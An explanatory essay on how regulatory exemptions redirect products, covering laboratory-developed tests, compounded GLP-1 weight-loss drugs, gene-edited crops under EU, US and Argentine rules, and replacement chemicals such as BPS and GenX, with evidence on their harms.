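A laboratory-developed test is a test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For example, a hospital laboratory might develop its own procedure for detecting a mutation, using purchased chemicals and machines, and report the result to the patient's doctor. A company that packages the same chemicals as a kit for other laboratories is selling a medical device, and may need 510(k) clearance or premarket approval.

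After 1976, the FDA did not enforce most device requirements against laboratory developed tests, according to its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), although Congress never wrote an exemption for them into the device law. At the time, laboratories made these tests in small volumes for local patients, often to diagnose rare diseases, and specialists ran them by hand in the institution treating the patient. Laboratories also had a separate regulator, and since 1988 they have had to meet federal standards known as CLIA, which cover staff, quality control and regular checks of accuracy. But Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, points out that CLIA does not cover clinical validity, meaning whether what a test measures actually indicates the disease.

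Laboratory-developed tests are designed, made and used in a single laboratory, but this no longer implied a small scale once companies began testing samples from the whole country in one building. The FDA estimated in 2024 that 1,181 laboratories offered 79,114 of these tests and would add about 10,013 a year. Both test counts come from a model because there is no reliable inventory, so the category's growth rate since 1976 is unknown. The agency also suspected some firms of using the name for tests that did not meet the definition, a form of relabelling that would require no change to the test.

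The 2024 rule would have ended the exemption in stages over four years, with exceptions for most existing tests and some tests for unmet needs. The FDA estimated the benefits at $3.51 billion a year and the costs at $1.29 billion, at a 7% discount rate. But the ranges were wide, and the lowest benefit estimate ($0.99 billion) was well below the highest cost estimate ($3.56 billion). The agency also conceded that the rule could leave laboratories with less money to develop tests.

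On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that a "device" is a physical object and a laboratory test is a professional service. A radiologist who uses a device to take an X-ray does not become a device manufacturer by reading it. The government did not appeal, and FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the old wording that September. Papagiannopoulos thinks companies could use the same reasoning in disputes over clinical software and AI.

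The argument has since moved to CLIA. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* reports that in July 2026 two federal agencies asked for comments on the CLIA rules, including how laboratories should validate their own tests. A House bill, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, would also address these tests through CLIA. Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, reports that a pathologists' society expects the agencies to loosen the rules, and warns that this could lead to more misdiagnoses.

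The main argument for the exemption is speed. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the plaintiffs, argues that laboratories can turn new science into a usable test quickly. Tests for the BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, began in laboratories and later became part of approved products. The association also cites a 2018 comparison by Kim and colleagues of three kinds of cancer mutation test, in which laboratory-developed and FDA-approved versions both exceeded 97% accuracy. However, those mutations were well understood, and the study checked whether laboratories found them, which CLIA already covers.

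The FDA does not apply the exemption to tests for a declared emergency, so Covid-19 showed what happens without it. In February 2020, American laboratories that had developed their own coronavirus tests could not use them on patients without the agency's authorization, and the government's own test kit was faulty. The requirement delayed useful tests while the virus spread largely unseen for weeks, until the FDA let laboratories start testing before authorization on February 29. But many of the tests did need review. When FDA officials looked back at the first 125 applications from laboratories, they found design or validation problems in 82.

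Without review, doubtful tests can reach many patients. Theranos, a blood-testing company, ran its unreliable machines in its own laboratory and later voided or corrected tens of thousands of results. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that positive results from prenatal blood tests for five rare conditions were wrong about 85% of the time. Much of this error rate is due to the rarity of the conditions. If a condition affects 1 in 10,000 pregnancies and a test gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 healthy pregnancies, the test will produce about ten false alarms for each true case. The harm came largely from patients not knowing that a positive result was likely to be false, and the FDA's labelling rules would have required the companies to disclose how well their tests performed.

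### Compounded drugs

Pharmacists have long altered medicines for patients who can't use the standard product. They might turn a tablet into a syrup for a child, or leave out a dye that causes an allergic reaction. Nobody could run a trial of every mixture, so section 503A of the American drug law, added in 1997, exempts these compounded drugs from premarket review and from the manufacturing standards that drug companies must meet. The pharmacist generally needs a prescription for a particular patient, and may not regularly copy drugs already on the market.

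The New England Compounding Center had a pharmacy licence from Massachusetts, but it operated as a drug manufacturer, shipping in bulk to clinics in many states. In 2012, mould got into its steroid injections, which doctors used mainly for back pain. By October 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 753 infections, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths.

Congress responded in 2013 with section 503B, which created a middle category called the outsourcing facility. These facilities can supply hospitals without a prescription for each patient, but they must register with the FDA, accept its inspections and follow its manufacturing standards. Their products still don't need FDA approval. In most cases they may make a drug from bulk ingredients only if the FDA has listed the ingredient as meeting a clinical need or if the drug is in shortage.

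The shortage rule mattered most for semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound. Both imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. Demand exceeded supply from 2022, and while the drugs were on the FDA's shortage list, both pharmacies and outsourcing facilities could copy them. Telehealth companies found customers, supplied a prescriber and sent the order to a pharmacy. Hims & Hers, one of the largest, reported more than $225 million in revenue from these drugs in 2024, the year it began selling them. There is no official count of patients because ordinary compounding pharmacies do not report their output to the FDA. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, estimated the number at about a million in 2025, though it has an interest in a high estimate.

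Most of the copying should have ended when the shortages did, in December 2024 for tirzepatide and February 2025 for semaglutide. Instead, many pharmacies added vitamin B12 or another vitamin, or offered unusual doses, because Section 503A allows a version of a marketed drug if the prescriber decides that a change makes a significant difference for that patient. The FDA does not accept that an added vitamin is enough. Foley's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* describes the agency's test, under which a mixture of semaglutide and B12 can count as a copy of two marketed drugs if it is given in the same way and each ingredient is within 10% of the marketed strength.

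Warnings from the FDA had little effect at first. The agency sent more than 55 letters in September 2025, mostly about misleading advertising, but Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that sellers largely carried on. It sent 30 more in February 2026, the same month Hims & Hers dropped a compounded copy of the Wegovy pill under legal threats, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

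CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that in September 2026 the FDA warned Empower Pharmacy, a major compounder in Texas, that it was making copies in "inordinate amounts". Inspectors had found the same statement of "significant difference" repeated across large numbers of prescriptions, or no statement at all. A Taiwanese news report, *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), adds that the agency called the claimed differences a pretext and criticized telehealth sites whose preset menus steer the prescriber. Requiring a prescription for each patient used to limit how much a pharmacy could make, but online questionnaires and preset menus have removed that limit. Similarly, a weight of 200 grams stopped being a good guide to what a drone could do.

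On April 30, 2026, the FDA proposed excluding semaglutide, tirzepatide and an older drug, liraglutide, from the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026) notes that this would not affect pharmacies operating under section 503A. Outsourcing facilities would therefore lose access to the drugs, while the less regulated 503A pharmacies could still argue that they compound them for individual patients.

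Patients have gained supply and lower prices. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* argues that outsourcing facilities helped meet demand when the approved drugs ran out. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a 72-year-old woman who paid $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide instead of $399 for Zepbound. Her doctor had refused to prescribe such a drug because of the side effects, but a website prescribed it after a short questionnaire. According to Frier Levitt's *FDA Proposes to Exclude GLP‑1 Receptor Agonists from the 503B Bulks List*, cost is not a legal reason to compound because the FDA treats it as separate from clinical need.

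By early 2025 the FDA had received more than 455 reports of adverse events linked to compounded semaglutide and more than 320 linked to compounded tirzepatide, many involving dosing errors, according to Pharmacy Times. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because the number of people who took the drugs and the number of unreported problems are unknown. Inspections are more direct evidence of poor quality. FDA's *Boothwyn Pharmacy LLC* (2026), a warning letter, describes a pharmacy that distributed tirzepatide after it had failed a sterility test. Outsourcing facilities, which are regulated more strictly, have had failures too. The one in FDA's *ProRx LLC* (2026) recalled semaglutide and tirzepatide because it could not assure their sterility.

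### Would the effort have gone into approved products?

These markets are evidence of redirection only if the people who built them would otherwise have worked on approved products. That is unlikely for most supplements. Before 1994, the alternative was usually regulation as a food, and few companies would pay for drug trials of a vitamin that any competitor could then sell.

A few products sat on the boundary between supplements and drugs. In the late 1990s, Pharmanex sold Cholestin, a supplement made from red yeast rice. It contained lovastatin, the same molecule as an approved cholesterol drug made by Merck, so Pharmanex was relabelling a known drug as a supplement. The FDA treated Cholestin as an unapproved drug and eventually won in court, because the 1994 Act generally bars ingredients that were approved as drugs before anyone sold them as supplements.

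The Act's rule on ingredients also protects drug developers. In 2005, BioStratum, which was testing a form of vitamin B6 against diabetic kidney disease, asked the FDA to keep it out of supplements, and in 2009 the agency agreed. A later owner started a large trial but went bankrupt before finishing it, so competition from supplements was not the drug's only problem. Amarin, by contrast, paid for a trial of purified fish oil in 8,179 patients even though fish-oil capsules were already widely sold as supplements. The trial showed in 2018 that the drug reduced heart attacks and strokes.

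Laboratory tests offer better evidence because several companies have both sold tests without FDA approval and sought approval. Exact Sciences developed a stool test for bowel cancer that LabCorp sold as a laboratory test from 2003. LabCorp withdrew the test after the FDA said in 2007 that it needed approval. Exact then developed a successor, Cologuard, tested it on about 10,000 people and won approval in 2014. Foundation Medicine sold its cancer gene test through its own laboratory from 2012 and had a version approved in 2017. GRAIL began selling Galleri, a blood test for many cancers, in 2021 while it was still running the studies it needed for approval.

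The exemption let these companies earn money and collect data before approval, which they still wanted, partly because it makes insurers more likely to pay. That supports the defence of the exemption, although patients were sold tests before the main evidence was in. But these are well-known successes. A laboratory that kept selling an exempt test and never ran a trial would leave little trace, and the 79,114 may include many such tests. The 2024 rule would have given researchers a before-and-after comparison, but the court struck it down before its first stage began.

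Compounded weight-loss drugs involve the least redirection. Pharmacies and telehealth companies had no drug research to move and didn't need any, because Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly had already paid for the trials. Adding B12 changes a drug's legal position more than its effect. Both companies have continued to test new weight-loss drugs, so copying has not visibly reduced the reward for further trials, which is the more serious worry. The FDA (2026) has warned companies for marketing one of these new drugs, retatrutide, which is still in trials and which pharmacies may not legally compound.

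An older case shows that copying can hurt a company that seeks approval. For years, pharmacies had compounded an injection to prevent premature birth for around $15 a dose. In February 2011 the FDA approved a version called Makena, which KV Pharmaceutical priced at $1,500. After an outcry, the agency said it did not intend to act against pharmacies that kept making the cheap version, and KV filed for bankruptcy the next year. KV blamed the FDA's decision, though Makena's price and KV's earlier manufacturing violations had also hurt the company. The pharmacies had never been required to test whether the injection worked, but Makena's accelerated approval required a confirmatory trial. The trial found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

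## Crop breeding records under rules for genetic modification

Pharmacies added vitamin B12 to semaglutide to change its legal category. Plant breeders can sometimes change a crop's legal category by producing the same trait with a different method, because many countries regulate crops partly by how they are made. Breeding records can therefore show whether the law affects which method breeders choose.

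### Three ways to change a genome

Transgenic modification inserts a gene from a species that the plant could not breed with, often a bacterium. With the usual techniques, the breeder cannot choose where in the plant's DNA the gene lands.

In mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals that damage DNA at random, then grow thousands of plants and keep the few with a useful change. The process adds no foreign gene, but it causes many other changes. In 2017 Krasileva and colleagues reported about 10 million mutations in the protein-coding DNA of 2,735 lines of chemically treated wheat, or more than 3,600 per line. Breeders remove most unwanted mutations by repeatedly crossing the plant with an untreated variety.

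Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In CRISPR, the most common technique, a strand of RNA guides a cutting protein to a matching sequence. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or gaining a few nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which usually disables the gene. Other techniques replace a single letter or insert a longer sequence. A small edit can be identical to a natural mutation, in which case no laboratory test can distinguish them.

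### Herbicide tolerance in canola

In canola, a type of oilseed rape, one kind of trait can arrive by different legal routes. In the late 1980s, Canadian researchers treated immature pollen cells with a mutation-causing chemical and selected plants that survived imidazolinone herbicides. These herbicides block AHAS, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids. The surviving plants had single-letter changes in their AHAS genes, which kept the herbicide from binding but left the enzyme working. Seed companies sell the result as Clearfield canola.

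Monsanto's Roundup Ready canola is transgenic. It has two bacterial genes, one for an enzyme that the herbicide glyphosate cannot block and one for an enzyme that breaks glyphosate down.

A third company, Cibus, used a short synthetic strand of DNA to try to edit an AHAS gene. It later told Canadian regulators that the useful mutation had probably arisen by chance as the cells grew in the laboratory. In 2020 Greenpeace and other groups announced a test that detects the mutation. But the plant's status in Europe depended on how the mutation had arisen, which the test could not show.

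| Herbicide-tolerant canola | EU, late 2026 | US biotechnology rules, late 2026 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis (Clearfield) | Exempt | Exempt | Safety review |
| Transgenic (Roundup Ready) | Authorization | Petition, granted in 1999 | Safety review |
| Edited AHAS gene | Authorization | Exempt if no plant-pest DNA | Safety review |

Canada's rules depend on whether the trait is new, so its regulators reviewed both Clearfield and Roundup Ready canola in 1995. By 2010, transgenic varieties covered roughly nine-tenths of the country's canola fields, and Clearfield less than a tenth. In the EU, farmers can grow Clearfield but no transgenic canola. This difference is consistent with the law affecting the choice of method, but European shoppers' dislike of transgenic food would produce the same pattern. The products are also imperfect substitutes, because breeders have found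 it hard to get good glyphosate tolerance from a simple mutation.

### The European boundary

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempts mutagenesis. French farm groups that objected to herbicide-tolerant varieties made by mutagenesis brought a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 the court held that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same authorization as transgenic ones. In 2023 it held that random mutagenesis does not lose the exemption just because it is done on cells in a laboratory dish, as it was for Clearfield canola.

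A new regulation will exempt many edited plants. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), a "category 1" plant escapes the GMO rules once a regulator has verified that it meets these conditions:

- each substitution or insertion is no longer than 20 nucleotides, though deletions can be any length;
- each protein-coding sequence has at most three such changes;
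- the plant has at most 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning per basic set of chromosomes;
- the intended traits do not include herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide.

Breeders may also insert longer sequences if these come from plants that could be crossed with the crop. Edited plants that don't meet every condition belong to category 2. They still require authorization, but regulators can ask for less safety data than they do for transgenic plants.

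The trait exclusion applies only to the newer methods. A breeder who edits one letter of an AHAS gene will need authorization, while one who obtains the same change with a chemical will not. The stated reason for the exclusion is the danger of resistant weeds and heavier spraying, though the regulation also states that this danger exists "regardless of the breeding technique". According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), the exclusion of herbicide tolerance came from Parliament's position, and the Council accepted it as part of a compromise.

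The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules.

### The American boundary

In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates engineered crops as possible plant pests. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the rules cover an engineered organism if the plant, the source of the new DNA or the means of delivering it is a plant pest, or if the agency has reason to believe that the engineered organism is a plant pest. Many transgenic crops are covered because their developers used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, to carry the gene into the plant. The rules do not cover most edited crops if no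 pest DNA remains in them.

Developers can also avoid the rules with a transgenic plant. Scotts Miracle-Gro had developed a glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass that contained an *Agrobacterium* gene and therefore needed APHIS's permission. For a later glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass, the company took DNA from other plants and shot it into the cells on metal particles. In 2011 USDA agreed that the bluegrass was outside its rules. Both grasses had the same trait and the same risk of spreading it to wild grasses, so the change of method looks much more like a response to the law than a technical improvement.

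The 2020 SECURE rule replaced the plant-pest test with exemptions based on the genetic change. It exempted plants with a single change that conventional breeding could have produced, such as a deletion or the substitution of one DNA base. On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck the rule down. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the court faulted APHIS for not analyzing conflicting scientific evidence about the conventional-breeding exemption. The court left earlier decisions in place, partly because the agency had exempted at least 99 plants.

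After the older rules returned, APHIS (2024) told permit applicants that they could remove any genetic constructs that no longer met the definition of a regulated article. But developers of regulated plants again had to petition for each new transformation event (each separate insertion of a gene), even when APHIS had already cleared the same gene in the same crop.

USDA has been planning a replacement. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered from conventional organisms. It planned to publish a proposal in July, but the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported in August that the proposal had not appeared. The old petition process was still in use in November, when APHIS announced a new petition for engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

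### Mutant varieties and American inquiries

A database of mutant crop varieties run by two United Nations agencies gives little sign that rules on transgenic crops pushed many breeders into mutagenesis. Such a shift should have raised registrations of mutant varieties after the rules arrived around 1990. The database listed 2,252 varieties in 2000 and now lists more than 3,400. Breeders had therefore released about two-thirds of them by 2000, many before any country regulated transgenic crops, and the database shows no surge since. It relies on voluntary reports and most of its entries come from Asia, so it could miss a shift among European seed companies. It also counts every variety equally, regardless of how widely it is grown.

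American records are more detailed. Developers who think their plant is outside the rules can send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry. In fiscal 2025 the agency answered these in 28 days on average, whereas a petition should take six months and requires an assessment of plant-pest risk. APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) gives the number of answers each year:

| Fiscal year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
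|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 85 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 44 | 69 |

The figures for 2021 to 2024 count confirmations that a plant was exempt under SECURE. Half of the 168 answers to inquiries from 2011 to 2020 came in 2020, just as SECURE was about to end the inquiry process. Either developers rushed to settle the status of plants they already had, or APHIS cleared its backlog. The jump reflects when inquiries were filed or answered, since breeders could not have created so many new plants in one year.

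The traits in the early inquiries differed from those of most transgenic crops. A Pennsylvania State University researcher asked about a mushroom that browns more slowly, DuPont Pioneer about maize with a different starch, and Calyxt, then a small company, about wheat that resists mildew. Each had produced the trait by disabling existing genes.

The mix of developers also changed with the rules. Large biotechnology companies filed 75% of petitions from 1992 to 2020, but only 8% of the requests for SECURE's review of non-exempt plants. Small and medium-sized companies filed 80% of those requests. After petitions returned, large companies filed five of the ten that APHIS classified in fiscal 2025. Cheaper technology could explain why small companies' share rose after 2020, but not why it then fell. The fall is some evidence that petitions deter small developers, though with only ten petitions,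 the timing of a few companies' filings could also explain it.

### Edited and transgenic products in Argentina

Argentina has exempted many edited organisms since 2015. Its regulators decide case by case whether a product contains a "new combination of genetic material", and small mutations generally do not count as one, according to *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety*.

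*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared the products that passed this test with the transgenic ones Argentina had approved since 1996. Multinational companies developed most of the transgenic products, and a single company accounted for 40% of the transgenic crops. Most were maize, soybeans or cotton, and most tolerated herbicides or resisted insects.

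The exempt products, mostly gene-edited, came from a wider group of developers. Argentine research institutes and small companies developed about half, foreign small companies developed most of the rest, and multinationals developed only a few. The products included animals and more kinds of crop. Herbicide tolerance was still common, but none resisted insects or viruses.

Whelan and colleagues also conclude that edited products reach the market much faster, but they compared the number of regulatory decisions per year rather than timing any product from laboratory to sale. Many of the edited "products" were unfinished projects whose developers wanted a preliminary opinion, and some may never go on sale.

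### Law or technology?

The Argentine comparison also cannot separate the effect of the exemption from that of the technology, because most of the transgenic products predate CRISPR. A 2011 industry survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a transgenic trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. Companies spent much of the rest finding and testing genes. A breeder who already knows which gene to disable avoids much of that work, so gene editing would attract small companies even if the law treated both methods alike.

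Choices that make little difference to the finished plant are better evidence of the law's effect. Scotts' bluegrass is one example, and editing plants without ever putting foreign DNA into their cells is another. In 2015 Woo and colleagues did this by delivering a ready-made CRISPR protein with its guide RNA, and they said one reason was to ease regulatory concerns. The technique also has practical advantages. Breeders can often remove foreign DNA later by crossing, but this is slow or impractical in crops such as potatoes and grapevines.

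### Does a limit on changes favour simple edits?

A limit on the number of changes mainly affects projects that would otherwise slightly exceed it. Disabling a gene often takes one small deletion per copy, far below the EU's limit of 20 changes per set of chromosomes. Even complex projects may fit within the limit. In 2018 Sánchez-León and colleagues reported a low-gluten wheat with mutations in up to 35 genes. The Commission's original proposal of 20 changes per plant would have excluded it, but bread wheat has six sets of chromosomes, so its limit under the final rule is much higher.

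SECURE's limit of one change was more likely to matter, especially for wheat, where a breeder may have to disable several copies of a gene to see any effect. APHIS widened the exemptions in November 2024 to allow some combinations of changes, weeks before the court struck down the rule. APHIS's annual counts do not separate simple edits from complex ones, so they cannot show whether the limit led breeders to avoid complex edits. Simple edits would probably dominate even without a limit, because they are the easiest to make.

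The EU limit of three changes within a protein-coding sequence could matter more for breeders who want to redesign a protein. They could respond by making fewer changes or by editing the regulatory DNA that controls when a gene is active, where changes do not count towards the limit. Breeders can also combine edits by crossing plants. The offspring of two category 1 plants keep that status without a new check, so a breeder could make 15 changes in each parent and combine them. Adding the same changes by re-editing one plant would require verification.

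The number of genetic changes in a plant is a weak guide to risk. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, found that plants with the permitted types and numbers of changes already exist through spontaneous mutation. That supports treating that many changes as natural, but one deletion can matter more than 20 changes that have no effect on the plant.

Excluding herbicide tolerance gives breeders a clearer reason to change methods, because chemical mutagenesis remains exempt. The regulation requires the Commission and member states to monitor the effects of this exclusion. If the exclusion redirects breeders, new herbicide-tolerant varieties should continue to come from mutagenesis after 2028, while gene editing replaces it for other traits.

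## Replacement chemicals: monitoring and toxicity studies

When a government restricts one chemical but not its close relatives, companies can switch to a less regulated molecule that does the same job, just as plant breeders can switch to a less regulated method. Chemical companies look for these substitutes because their customers still want receipts that print and pans that don't stick. Laboratories can measure both the original molecule and its replacement in urine, blood and water, which gives researchers a record they lack for most exempt products.

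A regrettable substitution is the replacement of a restricted product by a less-studied one that proves as harmful or worse. A case must meet four conditions:

- a regulator restricted the original chemical;
- companies adopted the replacement because of the restriction;
- scientists knew less about the replacement at the time;
- later evidence shows that it does comparable harm.

Many writers define regrettable substitution more loosely. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, which dates the concept to 2011, also counts replacements that nobody has tested broadly enough. By that definition, a substitution can be regrettable even if the new chemical turns out to be harmless.

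The solvent 1-bromopropane nearly meets the strict definition. In 1997 the US workplace regulator cut its limit for methylene chloride, a suspected carcinogen, from 500 parts per million to 25. The regulator had no limit for 1-bromopropane, which companies were starting to use instead of methylene chloride and similar solvents. According to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*, reports of severe nerve damage among workers emerged within months of the switch. The second condition is the least certain, because some companies were replacing solvents that damage the ozone layer.

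### Bisphenols in human urine

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA), which can act like the hormone oestrogen, in hard plastics, food-can linings and thermal paper, the heat-sensitive kind used for shop receipts. The EU banned BPA from baby bottles in 2011 and limited it to 0.02% of thermal paper by weight from 2020. Many companies then switched to bisphenol S (BPS) in the paper, according to *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH*.

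European receipts therefore meet the first two conditions fairly well. American baby bottles do not, because the FDA withdrew its permission for BPA in 2012 only after manufacturers had stopped using it. They stopped because of customers' worries, and perhaps because they expected a ban.

Bisphenols leave the body within about a day, so urine shows only recent exposure. In 2015, Ye and colleagues published measurements of stored urine collected from American volunteers between 2000 and 2014. BPA levels declined after about 2010 and BPS levels rose, while bisphenol F (BPF), another replacement, showed no clear trend. The volunteers were not a representative sample.

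In later surveys, the share of people with detectable levels of each chemical varies by place, as the table shows. The national figures come from *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, the Thai figures from *Exposure to Bisphenol A and Its Analogs among Thai School-Age Children* and the rural figures from *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities*. The rural samples are about seven years newer than the latest US national data.

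| People tested | BPA | BPS | BPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national survey, 2013–14 | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| Thai schoolchildren, 2019–20 | 80% | 17% | 31% |
| Rural residents | 49% | 100% | 24% |

Detection rates are a rough measure because more sensitive laboratory tests find a chemical in more people, so average concentrations are more useful here. The Thai children had, on average, about 100 times as much BPA in their urine as either replacement, but *Exposure to New Emerging Bisphenols Among Young Children in Switzerland* found higher average levels of both BPS and BPF than of BPA in infants and toddlers.

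Exposure has therefore moved from BPA towards its replacements in some populations but not others. Urine tests can't show whether people are better off, because that depends on how harmful each chemical is at the doses they receive.

### How potent are the replacements?

Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, searched for all research on the two chemicals' effects up to June 2014 and found 32 studies, only seven of which used live animals. More than 75 studies of people had already linked BPA to health problems, so the third condition is easy to meet.

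Seventeen of the studies tested BPA and a replacement in the same assay. With BPA's oestrogenic potency set at 1, BPF averaged 1.07 and BPS 0.32. If these averages held in the body, replacing BPA with the same amount of BPS would cut oestrogenic activity by about two-thirds, while BPF would leave it almost unchanged. But the results varied widely, from 0.10 to 4.83 for BPF and from 0.01 to 0.90 for BPS.

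Rochester and Bolden conclude that BPS and BPF are as hormonally active as BPA. That is reasonable for BPF but overstates the activity of BPS in these assays, which measure the classic oestrogen receptor in the cell's nucleus. Stronger evidence against BPS comes from two studies of receptors on the cell's outer membrane, in which it was at least as potent as oestradiol, the body's main oestrogen. Zebrafish kept in water containing BPS also laid fewer eggs.

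Later work has not produced a single ranking of BPA and its substitutes by toxicity. In *Comparison of the Effect of BPA and Related Bisphenols on Membrane Integrity*, a study of human adrenal cells, BPF was more toxic than BPA and BPS was less toxic. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a literature review, finds that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system but less likely to damage DNA. *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology* rejects both the claim that the substitutes are all safer and the claim that they are all more hazardous.

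EU law now puts BPS in the same reproductive toxicity category as BPA. This is good evidence that BPS can cause similar kinds of harm, but the category does not measure how much harm people suffer at everyday doses. Regulators disagree about that even for BPA. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, while Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a figure 1,000 times higher. Because the harm from BPA is so uncertain, nobody can calculate whether the switch to BPS increased or reduced total harm.

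### GenX and flame retardants

PFAS are a group of thousands of chemicals whose very strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them useful as coatings and very slow to break down. Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, to make non-stick plastics. Although PFOA was not banned, eight companies agreed with the EPA in 2006 to phase it out by 2015. DuPont replaced it with a related compound called GenX, which the EPA allowed in 2009 under an order that required further tests.

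GenX later turned up in drinking water taken from the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of the factory. Researchers tested the blood of 344 Wilmington residents in 2017 and 2018, after the factory had cut its discharges, and found no GenX. Because GenX leaves the body in days, blood tests can make past exposure look less widespread than it was. They are more reliable for PFOA, which takes years to leave the body. PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999 and 2018.

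The EPA's estimate of how toxic GenX is relative to PFOA reversed between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 the agency set the reference dose for GenX, the daily amount it considers safe over a lifetime, at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The reference dose for PFOA was then 20, so GenX appeared roughly seven times as toxic. In 2024 the agency cut the PFOA dose to 0.03 because the evidence on PFOA had changed, which made GenX appear one-hundredth as toxic as PFOA. GenX is still hardly a safe replacement, since it persists in water and has such a low reference dose.

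Manufacturers added brominated flame retardants called PBDEs to sofa foam until the American producer agreed with the EPA to stop making two of the main mixtures by the end of 2004. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement on chemicals and brain development, reports that manufacturers substituted other halogenated compounds and organophosphates without adequate study of their effects on developing brains. Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American sofas in 2012. They found TDCPP, a chlorinated organophosphate, in 24% of the sofas bought before 2005 and 52% of those bought later.

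TDCPP only partly meets the third condition, because manufacturers had removed it from children's pyjamas in the late 1970s after it caused mutations in bacteria. They had less information about its effects on the brain. In 2015 Behl and colleagues found that several organophosphates were about as active as a PBDE in tests on cells, worms and fish. This finding supports the fourth condition, but the tests can't show whether sofas now do children as much harm as before.

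### Why the next chemical is often legal

A close relative is a practical choice because, as *Grouping strategies* points out, structurally similar chemicals often do the same job without major changes to factories or product tests. They are also likely to have similar toxic effects. Switching to one may not take much research, so it redirects much less effort than inventing a product that needs neither chemical.

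American law made the switch easier. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without safety tests. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that the ban was the least burdensome remedy. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days before production, but it didn't have to run a standard set of safety tests and could proceed if the agency took no action. A company that switched to a chemical already on the EPA's list of existing chemicals usually didn't have to give notice.

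A 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. The agency must now rule on the risks of each new chemical before anyone makes it for sale, and must review existing chemicals in order of priority. When it writes a ban, it must consider whether better alternatives will be available. But listed chemicals can generally stay on sale while awaiting review, and the agency still assesses most of them one at a time. The Act also leaves food packaging to the FDA.

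EU law requires companies to provide safety data only if they make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* warns that several replacements made in small amounts can therefore enter the market with little assessment. A company that replaced 5 tonnes of one chemical with 0.9 tonnes of each of six others would sell more in total without registering any of them. There is no good evidence of how often companies split their production for this reason.

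The EU's "no data, no market" rule has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors found that restricting one of these chemicals takes five years on average, and that companies often replace it with another.

### Substitutions that reduced harm

Nobody has taken a random sample of chemical restrictions and counted how many replacements turned out badly. Researchers found the familiar cases by looking for failures, so those cases can't show how common failure is.

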